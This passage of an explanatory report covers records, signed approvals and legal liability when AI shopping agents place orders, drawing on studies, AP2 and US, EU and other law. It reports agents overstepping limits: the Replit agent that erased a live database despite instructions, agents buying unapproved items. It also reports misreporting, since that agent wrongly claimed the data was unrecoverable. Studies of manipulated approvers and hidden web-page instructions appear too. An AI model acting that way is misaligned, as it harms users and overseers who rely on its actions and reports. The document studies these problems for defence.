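The first method let unsafe actions through, while the second ran out of answers. The researchers wrote the cases and decided the right outcomes, so the test doesn't show how often such changes happen in practice. They also ran 164 simulated airline and shopping tasks with each of three models, for 492 runs. Their software reduced the number of runs with an unsafe action from 75 to 8. But the software relies on developers to specify what each action depends on. If they leave out return terms, it won't detect changes to them.

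### What the person saw

Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that a log entry that reads "Alice approved" doesn't show what Alice approved. They propose saving the evidence shown to the reviewer, along with the version of the software that displayed it, so that someone can reconstruct the screen later. They tried this on public records of code review, translation and writing assistance. In all 252,386 cases with saved content, the content matched its original digest, but they didn't test whether the old screens would look the same when reconstructed.

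The screen should be generated from the actual values. An agent's summary may describe the order it was supposed to place instead of the one it is about to place, either by mistake or because someone has manipulated it. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models act as approvers, a job that some companies already give to models, and judge 23 bad requests and 11 harmless ones. The models refused 30 percent of the bad requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98 percent when they saw a card that separate software had generated from the real values. In one case, the agent said it was emailing a report to the user's boss but didn't mention a second recipient. All 15 models approved the request when they saw the description and refused it when they saw the card, which listed both recipients.

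The models also refused 16 percent of the harmless requests when they saw the card, and none when they saw the description. Most of these refusals came from the test setup, since 88 of the 103 cited placeholder text that the researchers had used in place of a real message. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2 percent. The study had no human approvers, so it doesn't show how much a real manager would benefit from the card, and even an accurate card won't help someone who approves without reading it.

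A card also needs to show more than the payee and the amount. With a simulated approver who sometimes missed details, 20 percent of attacks succeeded when the card showed only these, compared with 6 percent when it showed everything. For the laptops, a card with only a supplier and a total would leave out the warranties.

The agent's explanation can help the manager understand a choice, but the screen should keep it separate from the values. Even with the accurate card, attacks on a simulated approver who believed whatever the agent wrote succeeded 54 percent of the time when the card included the agent's explanation, compared with 5 percent when it didn't. Removing the explanation made almost no difference to the 15 language models, which relied on the actual values. A cautious designer could hide the explanation until the manager asks for it.

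Even an accurate card can mislead if it shows one action by itself, as it would have for each of the two $3,200 orders. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a full log shows the combined result only to someone willing to piece the entries together. The laptop card could therefore include a line such as "This would be the second laptop order this week".

### Records that an outsider can verify

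Kodathala and colleagues also examined ten runtimes, the software frameworks developers use to run agents. By their reading, none produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. The runtimes stored approvals as unsigned values, so a supplier or a court couldn't tell if someone at the company had changed an entry later. In four of the eight approval mechanisms where the researchers could test this, the action could also change after the person had approved it. These findings describe the frameworks' defaults, and careful developers can close several of the gaps themselves.

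*Right to History* (2026) similarly criticizes two of these frameworks, LangGraph and OpenAI's, and concludes that the field has built tools for setting rules but not for proving what happened.

If the manager's phone signs the digest with a key that never leaves the phone, an outsider can verify that the phone signed those values. The signature doesn't prove that the screen showed them, because the part of the phone that signs the digest doesn't display the values it represents. An investigator still has to trust the software that drew the screen, which is another reason to record its version.

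### Receipts and disputes

In AP2, the merchant returns a signed receipt for the checkout, and the payment processor returns one for the payment. Each receipt identifies its issuer, gives the result, and contains the digest of the corresponding closed mandate. Rejected attempts also get receipts, so the company could show that its agent tried to place a $6,325 order and was refused.

If somebody disputes the purchase, AP2 requires these checks:

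1. Check the checkout mandate again under the merchant's rules, including any limits in the open mandate.
2. Calculate the digest of the merchant's signed order independently.
3. Confirm that the checkout receipt refers to this closed checkout mandate.
4. Check that the payment mandate belongs to the same order.
5. Confirm that the payment receipt refers to this closed payment mandate.

If everything matches, the mandates count under AP2 as evidence of what the user and each company saw. The evidence of what the user saw assumes that the trusted surface displayed the limits correctly.

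This evidence may be split among several companies. The merchant has the checkout records, and the wallet and payment processor have the payment records. The shopping agent can have both, but its provider may be the company the manager is complaining about. AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the records or how to retrieve them. The buyer's company should therefore keep its own copies, especially if it might have to prove the $6,300 limit itself, as the signer of a blank check has to prove a limit on the amount.

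Even a complete set of receipts leaves some questions open. The laptops could pass every check and still be too heavy for the two people who travel every week. The receipts don't show why the agent chose Supplier A or whether the agent's provider earned a commission, and a payment receipt doesn't show that the laptops arrived.

The receipts also can't show whether the limits matched the original request. In Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop, the agent's provider and the payment service could all have accurate records, but none would connect the charge to the instruction. Luitel suggests keeping the original request beside the limits the agent drew from it, so an investigator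 can compare them. Each company would also store the same short-lived reference number for the task.

Other efforts cover parts of this problem. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. According to Luitel, it wouldn't expressly require records that link one company's systems to another's. Mastercard and Google have developed a standard called Verifiable Intent. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says it lets merchants and card issuers check what a user approved without relying on one company's private logs. Verifiable Intent would still not show whether the user got a suitable laptop.

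### A model record for the laptop order

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for software that controls agents, requires a signed receipt for every action, including those the software refuses. The receipt has to cover the action and its context, the people and programs involved, the decision and the reason for it, any approval, and the outcome. A record of an open approval also needs to show who or what chose each value. For the laptop order, the first record could look like this:

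| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original request | "Order laptops for the five new hires, about $6,000" |
| Approver and time | Office manager, December 1, 2026, 9:12 a.m. |
| Who may complete it | The company's purchasing agent, identified by its version and key |
| Fixed values | Five laptops, delivered to the office, with no warranty or other extras |
| Limits | A model on the attached list; Supplier A, B or C; at most $6,300 including tax and delivery; returns for at least 14 days; one order |
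| Expiry | December 4, 2026, 5 p.m. |
| Facts relied on | Five people are due to start on December 14 |
| Display | A copy of the approval screen, generated from the values above, and the version of the software that drew it |
| Digest and signature | A digest of all these entries, signed by the manager's device |

The second record contains the digest of the first and lists the values in the finished order:

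| Detail | Value | Chosen by | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Five | Manager | One for each new hire |
| Warranty | None | Manager | Excluded in the approval |
| Model | Third on the list | Agent | Lightest model in stock |
| Supplier | Supplier A | Agent | Supplier B was $55 cheaper but couldn't deliver before December 14 |
| Price | $1,120 each, $6,160 with tax | Supplier A | Its quote of December 2 |
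| Returns | 14 days | Supplier A | Its standard terms |

The software then adds the result of the last check:

| Comparison on December 2, 2:40 p.m. | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed values unchanged | Passed |
| Open values within limits | Passed, with $140 to spare |
| Approval unexpired and unused | Passed |
| Facts still true | Passed: all five people are still due to start, and the quote is valid until December 9 |
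| Outcome | Order placed; order number and both receipts attached |

"Chosen by" should give the actual source of a value, which may not be the agent even when it seems to be. If the supplier's website had preselected a warranty and the agent had left it in the basket, the record should list the website's default as the source. This makes it easier to fix the right thing. When Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 236,532 translation decisions, they added a rule that let some apparently low-risk translations skip human review. The share of decisions that differed from the human reviewers' decisions rose from 5.3 to 10.6 percent. Because each record included the rule or earlier decision behind it, they could trace the increase to that one rule.

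When the agent makes a choice, the software should save the agent's reason and the quotes the agent compared. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) argues that a record has to preserve what the software relied on at the time, since otherwise the record shows what happened but not the basis for it. A reason that a language model gives later may sound convincing without being the real one. With the quotes, a reviewer can at least confirm that Supplier B couldn't deliver on time.

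The agent's account of the outcome needs checking as well. According to UT Austin's slides, in July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then wrongly said that nobody could restore the data. For the laptops, the company should get the order number from the supplier's system and add the delivery date once somebody at the office has counted five boxes.

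### Privacy and storage

These records can reveal who is joining the company, what it pays and which suppliers it turned down. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends keeping them detailed enough for an audit but no more revealing than necessary, and showing different people different parts. The manager would see the main steps and the result. An auditor would also see the software and rule versions. A new hire could see only what concerns them. The record doesn't need the new hires' names, because a reference to the personnel system is enough to confirm that five people are starting.

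Personal data is hard to delete from a log that nobody can secretly change. To allow deletion, the company can put only digests in the permanent log and keep the details in a separate store. The digests should include a random value, as AP2 requires. Otherwise, someone could guess a short entry, such as a name, and confirm the guess by calculating its digest. Once the company deletes the details, the remaining digest proves very little, so the company should keep the details for as long as a dispute over the order is realistic, which may be much longer than the 14-day return period.

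The records need little storage space. If the screen copy, quotes and two records for each order take up one megabyte, 5,000 orders a year need about five gigabytes. The agent's full working log could be far larger and more sensitive, since it may include every web page and email the agent read. The company could delete that log after a few months and keep the shorter record. The checks also take little time. In Kodathala and colleagues' system, handling a request for approval and verifying the signed answer each took less than four milliseconds, not counting network delays or the time a person needs to read the card.

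The larger burden is setting all this up and protecting it, so the amount of detail should depend on what could go wrong. For a $15 cable, the limit, the order number and the result of the check are probably enough. For an irreversible payment, the company should also keep the screen and the reasons.

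## Who is bound when a detail is filled in wrongly

Suppose the company's records prove that the agent added the five warranties without permission. The supplier still wants its $6,650, the company wants to pay only for the laptops, and the agent's provider relies on terms of service that disclaim responsibility for mistakes. A court would first ask whether the order counts as the company's act. If it does, the company needs another reason not to pay for the warranties.

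### Whether the program's order is the company's order

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. If the program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, the user faces the same legal consequences as with any other faulty tool. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews a forthcoming article in which DeMott takes this view of AI agents, calling such an agent "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", and not the legal agent of either. A legal agent must be able to consent, and it also needs its own assets because it may have to compensate its principal or a third party.

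Calling the software a tool usually hurts the company's position. A principal can sometimes disown a human agent who ignored instructions, but when a company's tool orders too much, the supplier has no one else to hold responsible.

Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which covers online contracts. Under section 14 (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*), two programs can form a contract even if nobody saw what they did or the terms they reached. The company therefore can't escape the contract merely because no employee looked at the basket. According to the law firm Proskauer's guide *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the Act applies only to parties who have agreed to deal electronically, but a court could infer that agreement from an online order.

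The Act also attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and its official comment includes the acts of the person's programs. The comment gives the example of a computer set up to order goods when it receives stock data within certain parameters. It doesn't discuss a program that orders outside its parameters, which is what happened with the warranties. Section 14 doesn't settle this either, because it leaves the contract's terms to other law, as in Ohio's version, reproduced in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* also distinguishes an agent's general authority to buy something from the user's assent to the purchase's specific terms.

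UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a model law on automated contracts in 2024 for countries to enact, and later published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated order is. If they haven't, the order is the act of the person who uses the system to place it. Factors in identifying that person include who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited. For the laptops, that person is almost certainly the company, although the provider built the agent. The unexpected result doesn't change whose act the order is.

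Attribution doesn't automatically make the company liable. Article 8, which countries may leave out, prevents the supplier from relying on an order if the company couldn't reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew or should have known that the company didn't expect it. Two businesses could also settle such questions in their own contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

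### What courts have decided so far

No court appears to have decided whether a purchase by an AI agent binds its user. The closest American ruling, Amazon v. Perplexity, was about access to computers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes how an AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser shops on Amazon for a user. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. In August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted an order that had barred the assistant from Amazon's site. It reasoned that the assistant was "a tool, not a person", so the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers under the federal anti-hacking statute.

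A laptop supplier could use this reasoning to argue that the company placed the order. But according to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the court ruled only on that kind of access and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. The result also depended on the user's browser contacting Amazon directly, so a court might rule differently on an agent that runs entirely on its provider's servers. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman suggests that a provider that does enough to help its users could become the legally relevant actor, but nobody yet knows how much is enough.

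A court in Hangzhou, China, held that a chatbot's promise of about $14,000 to a user didn't bind its provider, because AI can't make a legally recognized expression of intent. The provider had also warned users about errors (City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay*). In Moffatt v Air Canada (2024), by contrast, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Both cases concerned what a company's own chatbot told a member of the public, so they are weak guides to cases where an agent places orders for a buyer.

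### Blank checks in the hands of an outsider

If the order counts as the company's act, the company can still object that the agent filled in a detail wrongly. For checks, Section 3-407 of the Uniform Commercial Code (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 3-407*) makes the result of that objection depend on whether the person who filled in the blank was dishonest and on who is trying to collect.

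The plumber received a signed check with no amount and permission to write in up to $300, but he wrote $500. If he honestly thought the limit didn't include materials, the customer is still bound, and the plumber can enforce the check on its original terms. Those terms had no amount, so presumably he can collect the $300 he was allowed to write. If he wrote $500 to cheat the customer, the customer is discharged and owes him nothing on the check.

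The plumber might instead pass the check to a shop that gives value for it in good faith and has no notice of the problem. The shop can then collect the full $500.

| Who is collecting | The plumber made an honest mistake | The plumber was dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| The plumber | $300 | Nothing |
| The innocent shop | $500 | $500 |

The section's wording on outsiders mentions only fraudulent changes. But the official comment in PocketLaw places the loss on whoever left the document incomplete, and it would be odd if the shop did worse because the plumber was honest. The customer can try to recover the extra $200 from the plumber, but has to bear the loss if the plumber has disappeared.

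If the customer had written in $300 and the plumber had changed it to $3,000, the shop could collect only $300, because the customer had not left the amount blank.

According to the comment, the rule for blanks applies even if a thief steals the document and completes it. Bennett owed nothing in England after someone took his unfinished bill from an unlocked drawer. Under the American rule, he would probably have had to pay an innocent buyer.

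Other American rules treat tradable documents in much the same way. Under section 8-206 of the Code, if a share certificate has the necessary signatures but is otherwise incomplete, and someone fills in the rest wrongly, a buyer who paid for it without notice of the error can enforce it as completed. Section 7-208 covers warehouse receipts, which represent stored goods. If a warehouse signs a blank receipt and a clerk writes in 1,000 bags of coffee instead of 100, a good-faith buyer of the receipt can treat the figure as authorized. The official comment, which the Hawaii State Legislature publishes, calls signing receipts in blank "a dangerous practice" and puts the risk on the warehouse.

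### Two car finance forms

English car finance cases may be a closer comparison, because a laptop approval doesn't pass from buyer to buyer. In these cases, a customer signs a blank form, a dealer fills it in, and a finance company relies on it.

In United Dominions Trust v Western (1976), a car buyer signed a form in blank and left the dealer to fill in the figures. The dealer wrote in higher figures than they had agreed. The Court of Appeal held the buyer to the form because he had chosen to sign it in blank and couldn't show that he had taken reasonable care.

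In Mercantile Credit v Hamblin (1965), Mrs. Hamblin wanted to raise money on her car. She signed blank forms on the understanding that a dealer would find out how much she could get and report back. He filled them in and submitted them without reporting back. The Court of Appeal held that she was not bound. She owed the finance company a duty of care, but she had reasonably trusted a dealer who seemed respectable, and she had not authorized him to make an offer on her behalf.

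The buyer in Western wanted the purchase to go ahead and trusted the dealer to fill in the numbers, while Mrs. Hamblin had not yet decided to borrow. The office manager is in the buyer's position, because the approval was an instruction to buy. A manager who had asked only for a quote would be more like Mrs. Hamblin. How carefully the manager chose the agent could also matter. A company that had tested a well-known purchasing agent on past orders would have a better argument than one that gave its card to an unfamiliar browser extension.

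Western seems harsh on the customer, because a finance company can phone customers to confirm the figures before paying. The same result would seem even harsher if a seller could check the order by computer at almost no cost.

### What the supplier had reason to believe

If courts applied agency law to AI agents, the supplier could rely on apparent authority. Suppose the company had registered the agent on its account with the supplier and paid without complaint for ten earlier orders, six of which included warranties. The supplier could reasonably believe that the agent was allowed to buy warranties, whatever the manager had said privately. A supplier that had never dealt with the company would have a weaker case. The agent's own claim of authority is not enough, so the supplier would have to point to something the company did, such as giving the agent a company card.

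DeMott thinks apparent authority could be a basis for liability when a company presents software to outsiders, even though the software isn't a true agent. Mik doubts this because the doctrine requires the outsider to perceive two parties, and a customer dealing with a shopping bot on Amazon's site would probably regard it as part of Amazon. The doctrine fits even less well when two programs deal with each other and no person sees either. Mik also considers it unnecessary, because the user of a tool is liable without it.

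Apparent authority and the tool approach both usually make the company pay for an ordinary order, but they can differ if the supplier knows about a limit on what the agent may do. Apparent authority doesn't bind the company in that case, because a supplier that has been told the agent may not spend $6,650 cannot reasonably believe that it may. The tool approach has no such exception of its own, so to avoid paying, the company would have to rely on a rule like article 8 or on the law of mistake.

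The law of mistake is hard to apply when the seller is also a program. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The majority let the trades stand because the person who wrote the profiting program had not known that the other side would be mistaken. A laptop supplier might similarly argue that its software received the spending limit but none of its staff knew the limit. Article 8 handles this better because it also covers what the supplier should have known.

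### Keeping the laptops

A company can also become bound after the purchase by ratifying it, which means accepting an act it didn't authorize. Ratification has the same effect as permission given beforehand. A company can ratify through its conduct, such as by keeping the goods. Under a similar rule for checks in Section 3-407, a signer who later assents to a dishonest completion can no longer claim to be discharged by it.

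Ratification normally requires knowledge of the important facts, so the company does not ratify the order by unpacking the boxes before anyone has seen the invoice. If the manager reads the invoice on Monday, says nothing and hands out the laptops, the supplier can argue that the company has accepted the order. If a laptop breaks in March and the company claims under the warranty, it would be very hard for the company to deny that it bought the laptop.

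A principal generally can't ratify only the good parts of a single transaction, so keeping the laptops may mean accepting the warranties too. The manager should promptly object in writing and ask the supplier to agree that the company can use the laptops without accepting the warranties.

Agency law normally treats a principal as knowing the material facts that its agent knows. DeMott suggests that applying this rule to AI agents could simplify lawsuits about opaque systems. Applying it to ratification would be strange, however, because the agent had access to the whole order, so the company would be treated as knowing everything in it and might ratify it simply by opening a box. Mik is also wary of the rule, because courts developed it for knowledge in human brains and what a model "knows" is hard to extract. It seems fairer to base ratification on what the manager had actually learned.

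### How well the blank-check rule fits

Section 3-407 doesn't apply to the laptop approval because an instruction to buy goods isn't a negotiable instrument under the Code's definition, reprinted in the National Consumer Law Center's *Uniform Commercial Code Provisions on Checking*. A court could apply the rule to an AI agent's purchase only by analogy, so it matters whether the reasons for the rule also apply to that purchase.

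One reason is that checks circulate, and people would be reluctant to accept them if they had to investigate who had filled in each one. Laptop approvals don't circulate, but a supplier that receives thousands of automated orders has a similar need to rely on those orders, because it can't call every buyer to ask whether the agent followed its instructions.

Another reason is that the signer of a check can easily fill in the amount, whereas the manager couldn't have filled in the supplier and price without doing the agent's work. But setting a maximum price takes only a few seconds, so it is fair to expect the manager to set one, and to blame the manager less if the agent ignores it.

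The rule also assumes that only the signer and the person filling in the blank could have prevented the loss. With an AI agent, the provider may also have been able to prevent it, since it designed the agent and can change how it works overnight. The shop had no way to see the plumber's $300 limit, but a seller can receive an agent's spending limit in a signed file, which gives the seller notice of the limit and lets it check the order against it automatically.

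It is less clear what should happen to a seller that could have asked for the limits but didn't. The comment that NCLC reprints defines good faith as honesty and fair dealing, and distinguishes fair dealing from care. A careless seller could therefore still act in good faith. But if most sellers start checking limits, a court might decide that a seller that refuses to receive them is no longer dealing fairly.

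The distinction between honest and dishonest completion needs some adjustment too, because a program has no motive. A wrong guess by the agent resembles an honest mistake. If the provider had set the agent to add warranties for a commission, it would be more like the dishonest plumber, and the company would have good reason to refuse to pay the provider's fee.

### Arguments for placing the loss on each party

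The user chose the agent, wrote the approval and benefits when things go well, while the supplier had no say in any of this. Blycha and colleagues add that published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions, so a company can't plead that a particular mistake was unpredictable. But a company may be unable to prevent a mistake it can foresee, and a manager who set a firm limit has already taken the most obvious precaution.

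The provider can often do more about an error, because it may see the same one across thousands of customers and can correct it for all of them. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a human agent who overspends by $50 on overnight mail, without any authority to do so, has to pay the difference. Software can't pay, so the company bears that cost unless the provider does.

PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's view that claims over harm caused by an AI agent could rest on agency law, product liability, negligence or contract. In a hiring case, a court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool had acted as an agent of the employers using it, which could make Workday directly liable. Since January 2026, defendants in California who built, adapted or used an AI system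 have been unable to escape liability by blaming the software. This rule applies to both the company and the provider, but doesn't determine how they divide the loss.

**Making the provider pay for every mistake would also cause problems.** A company that regretted an order could blame the agent, and careful customers would pay higher fees to cover other customers' carelessness. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, would discourage the use of agents if companies had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. The contract may also limit what the company can recover. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, such terms don't bind consumers or regulators, and courts may scrutinize a disclaimer by a party that designed or controlled the agent.

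There is a good case for holding the seller responsible if it ignored a limit it received, or if its own website added the warranty to the basket. But most sellers can't see what a buyer authorized. Banks have the same problem, and PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a conference panel on how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated. If sellers were responsible for limits they couldn't see, any buyer who changed their mind could claim that an agent had made a mistake.

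Holding sellers responsible would be fairer if they knew the limits of an agent's authority. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests that providers use protocols that give sellers this information. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes an open standard that records the terms an agent agreed to before a purchase and blocks higher-risk choices until a person approves them.

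A rough calculation shows why access to the limits matters. Suppose a supplier receives 10,000 agent orders a year, and 1 percent of them exceed a limit by an average of $350, for a total excess of $35,000. Having managers review every finished order at $5 each would cost $50,000, more than the excess. If the supplier could check signed limits automatically for $5,000 a year, it should. If it never receives the limits, the provider should run the check before sending the order.

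The seller should therefore bear the loss if it ignored a limit it had received. Otherwise, the company should pay the seller, and recover the money from the provider if the agent broke a clear instruction. If the instruction was ambiguous and the agent read it reasonably, the company should bear the loss.

### The laptop dispute when the supplier saw no limit

In the first version of the dispute, the supplier receives an ordinary order for five laptops and five warranties, totaling $6,650. It does not know that the manager's figure was "about $6,000".

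The company almost certainly has to pay, because the order counts as the company's own act and nothing about it looked suspicious. The comparison with blank checks leads to the same result. The supplier's no-returns policy is also part of the contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's program, but here the company's own program made the mistake. A consumer might have further statutory rights, but a company buying office equipment usually has fewer.

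The company would have a stronger case if the order had been unusual. If the agent had ordered 500 laptops for a company that had never bought more than ten, a supplier that shipped them without asking could hardly deny that it had reason to suspect a mistake.

The company can then claim against the provider. The $900 cost of the warranties is a better measure of the loss than the $650 by which the order exceeded the manager's figure. The manager approved spending on laptops, so the $250 left over after buying them was not available for warranties. If the company keeps the warranties, a court might deduct their value to the company.

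The company has a weaker claim for the lost right to return the laptops, because the agent probably had authority to accept the supplier's ordinary terms. The company may also have suffered no loss unless it turns out not to want one of the laptops.

The provider might argue that "about $6,000" was vague, but that is a poor defense for the warranties, which the approval didn't cover at any price. A clause excluding the provider's liability would be a more serious obstacle and might leave the company paying the $900 itself.

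### The laptop dispute when the supplier received a signed limit

In the second version, the manager signs a limit of $6,300 for the whole order, and the supplier receives the limit before accepting. The agent still orders the laptops and warranties for $6,650, and the supplier's software accepts the order.

The supplier can't claim to be an outsider without notice, because it had a signed document showing the agent could spend no more than $6,300. Any apparent authority stopped at that figure. Under article 8, the company couldn't reasonably have expected a supplier to accept an order that broke the limit, and the supplier should have known the company didn't expect it. The company should therefore not have to pay the $6,650.

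If the two companies had agreed to check orders against the limit, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act might help too. When parties agree on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. The official comment's example is a buyer's system that changes an order for 100 items to 1,000. But the rule covers errors in transmission, and the supplier could argue that the agent had chosen the warranties before it sent anything.

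The company doesn't automatically owe $6,300 instead. The supplier never offered the laptops and warranties at that price, and a court would not normally invent a discount to bring the order down to it. If the warranties were separate items, the natural solution is to cancel them and leave an order for five laptops at $5,750. If the supplier sells the laptops only with warranties, the company should return the laptops for a refund. The supplier's ban on returns shouldn't prevent this, because the company never became bound by the order that contained it. But the company could lose the right to return them if it learned of the problem and then gave the laptops to the new hires.

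The supplier would also struggle to recover its loss from the provider. A human agent who wrongly claims authority may have to compensate an outsider, but not one who knew the authority was missing. The company might still have a claim against the provider for related costs, such as renting five laptops until replacements arrive.

A company that wants the supplier to share the risk has to reveal its maximum, which AP2 normally hides from merchants to protect the buyer's bargaining position. If it keeps the maximum hidden, it depends more heavily on the wallet's check.

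The supplier also has notice only of the limits it receives. If the agent had bought three warranties, the order would have cost $6,290 and passed. The company would have had to pay, as in the first version, and then try to recover the $540 for the warranties from the provider. The manager would have had to send the supplier the list of permitted items as well to make it responsible for that mistake.

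## Refunds and liability in consumer payments

A company that objects to an agent's order has to argue with the supplier or the agent's provider. A consumer may also be able to get the money back from a bank, because payment law gives consumers rights that businesses often lack. An American consumer who gives somebody access to an account normally pays for whatever that person buys. A European consumer can sometimes recover an authorized payment if the amount was unexpectedly high.

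Suppose a shopper lets an AI agent reorder groceries, which usually cost about $60. One week the agent misreads a calendar entry, buys food for a party the shopper isn't hosting, and spends $180. The shop delivers everything the agent ordered. For the European rules, the same amounts can be read as euros.

### Regulation E

Regulation E is the US federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. It limits a consumer's losses only if the transfer was "unauthorized". Under section 1005.2(m) (BankersOnline, *Part 1005*), a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

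This definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave an "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* defines an access device as a card, code or other means of getting into the account. The regulation's official comment applies the exclusion to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given, and makes the consumer "fully liable". Without the exclusion, the definition might help a shopper whose neighbor was supposed to spend $60 and spent $180. With it, the shopper pays the whole $180, even with a text message proving the limit. If a stranger had stolen the card and the shopper had reported it within two business days, the shopper could have lost at most $50.

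It probably doesn't help the shopper that the comment's examples are people and an AI agent is not. If the agent is the shopper's tool, the shopper initiated the transfer. If the company that runs the agent initiated it, the exclusion applies because the shopper gave that company the card details. The shopper also benefited by receiving $180 of groceries, though perhaps they were unwanted.

Liability is harder to determine when a criminal hijacks the agent. Another official comment treats a transfer as unauthorized if a criminal obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery. But a criminal who hides instructions in a web page may trick the agent into using the card details without ever obtaining them. A bank could argue that the consumer gave the card to the agent voluntarily, and the consumer could reply that the criminal actually initiated the transfer.

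Telling the bank to stop the agent protects the shopper against later transfers but not against the first mistake. The bank also has to recognize which transfers are the agent's. If the agent and the shopper use the same card number, the bank may have to block the card for both. A separate card for the agent avoids this.

### Notice before a regular payment changes

Regulation E also has a rule for recurring payments, which it defines as transfers that the consumer authorizes in advance to recur at "substantially regular intervals" (GPO, 2014). If the amount of the next transfer will differ from the last one or from what the consumer authorized, section 1005.10(d) requires the payee or the bank to send written notice of the amount and date at least ten days ahead. The consumer can then stop the payment by telling the bank at least three business days before it is due.

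With ten days' notice, a shop that charges for groceries every Monday would have to finalize each order more than a week early. The rule allows a more practical arrangement, in which the consumer agrees to receive notice only when a payment falls outside a chosen range. With a range of $40 to $80, the consumer would receive notice of the $180 order but not of the ordinary ones.

This protection depends on the form of the approval. It covers a weekly grocery subscription that the shop charges to a bank account. It probably doesn't cover an agent that checks the shopper's supplies and orders more when they run low, because those payments have no regular interval. Even where the rule applies, a missing notice doesn't make an authorized transfer unauthorized. The shopper would have a complaint about the notice, which is weaker than a right to the $180.

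### Credit cards

Under federal law, use of a credit card is unauthorized only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The cardholder's liability for unauthorized use is limited to $50. A person who presents someone else's card with the owner's consent usually has apparent authority. Under an official comment, the result for a family member or co-worker who overspends is the same as under Regulation E.

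In Martin v. American Express, an Alabama case from 1978, Martin gave his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. Martin said he had written to American Express beforehand to ask it not to let the account exceed $1,000. The court held him liable for the full amount because he had voluntarily let someone else use the card. His letter gave the company notice of a limit, much as a signed limit would today, but it didn't make the charges unauthorized.

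Credit cards offer grounds for a dispute that debit cards don't, as PYMNTS noted in its report on the bankers' conference. A credit card holder can dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, and can withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates. Regulation E, which covers debit cards, has no equivalent right, and a debit card holder's money has already left the account.

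These grounds help if the shop sent the wrong groceries, but much less if it sent exactly what the agent ordered. A shopper who turns the delivery away may be able to argue that they never accepted the goods, which is hard to maintain after putting the food in the fridge. Wagman points out that OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet preserve existing card dispute protections, but that these don't clearly determine who bears the loss when the agent's judgment was at fault.

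### The European refund right

The EU's second Payment Services Directive gives consumers a refund that does not depend on showing that a payment was unauthorized. Under Article 76, reproduced by Lewik, the payer can recover an authorized payment "initiated by or through a payee" if two conditions hold:

1. The authorization did not specify the exact amount.
2. The amount was more than the payer could reasonably have expected, given their previous spending, their contract with the bank and the circumstances.

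The payer has to prove both conditions if the bank asks. The bank must then refund the full payment, so a shopper who normally spends €60 but was charged €180 would get back all €180, not just the extra €120. Under Article 77 (Better Regulation, *Requests for refunds for payment transactions initiated by or through a payee*), the payer has eight weeks from the debit to claim, and the bank has ten business days to refund the money or refuse. A business can agree with its bank to give up these rights.

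The grocery order easily meets the second condition because it cost three times the usual amount. The other conditions are less certain when an agent is involved.

Article 76 applies only to payments initiated by or through the payee. A direct debit is initiated by the payee, and a card payment at a shop's checkout is initiated through the payee. If the agent instructs the shopper's bank to transfer €180 to the shop, the payment is initiated from the payer's side and Article 76 doesn't apply. The refund therefore depends on which payment method the agent used, and the shopper may not know which one it was.

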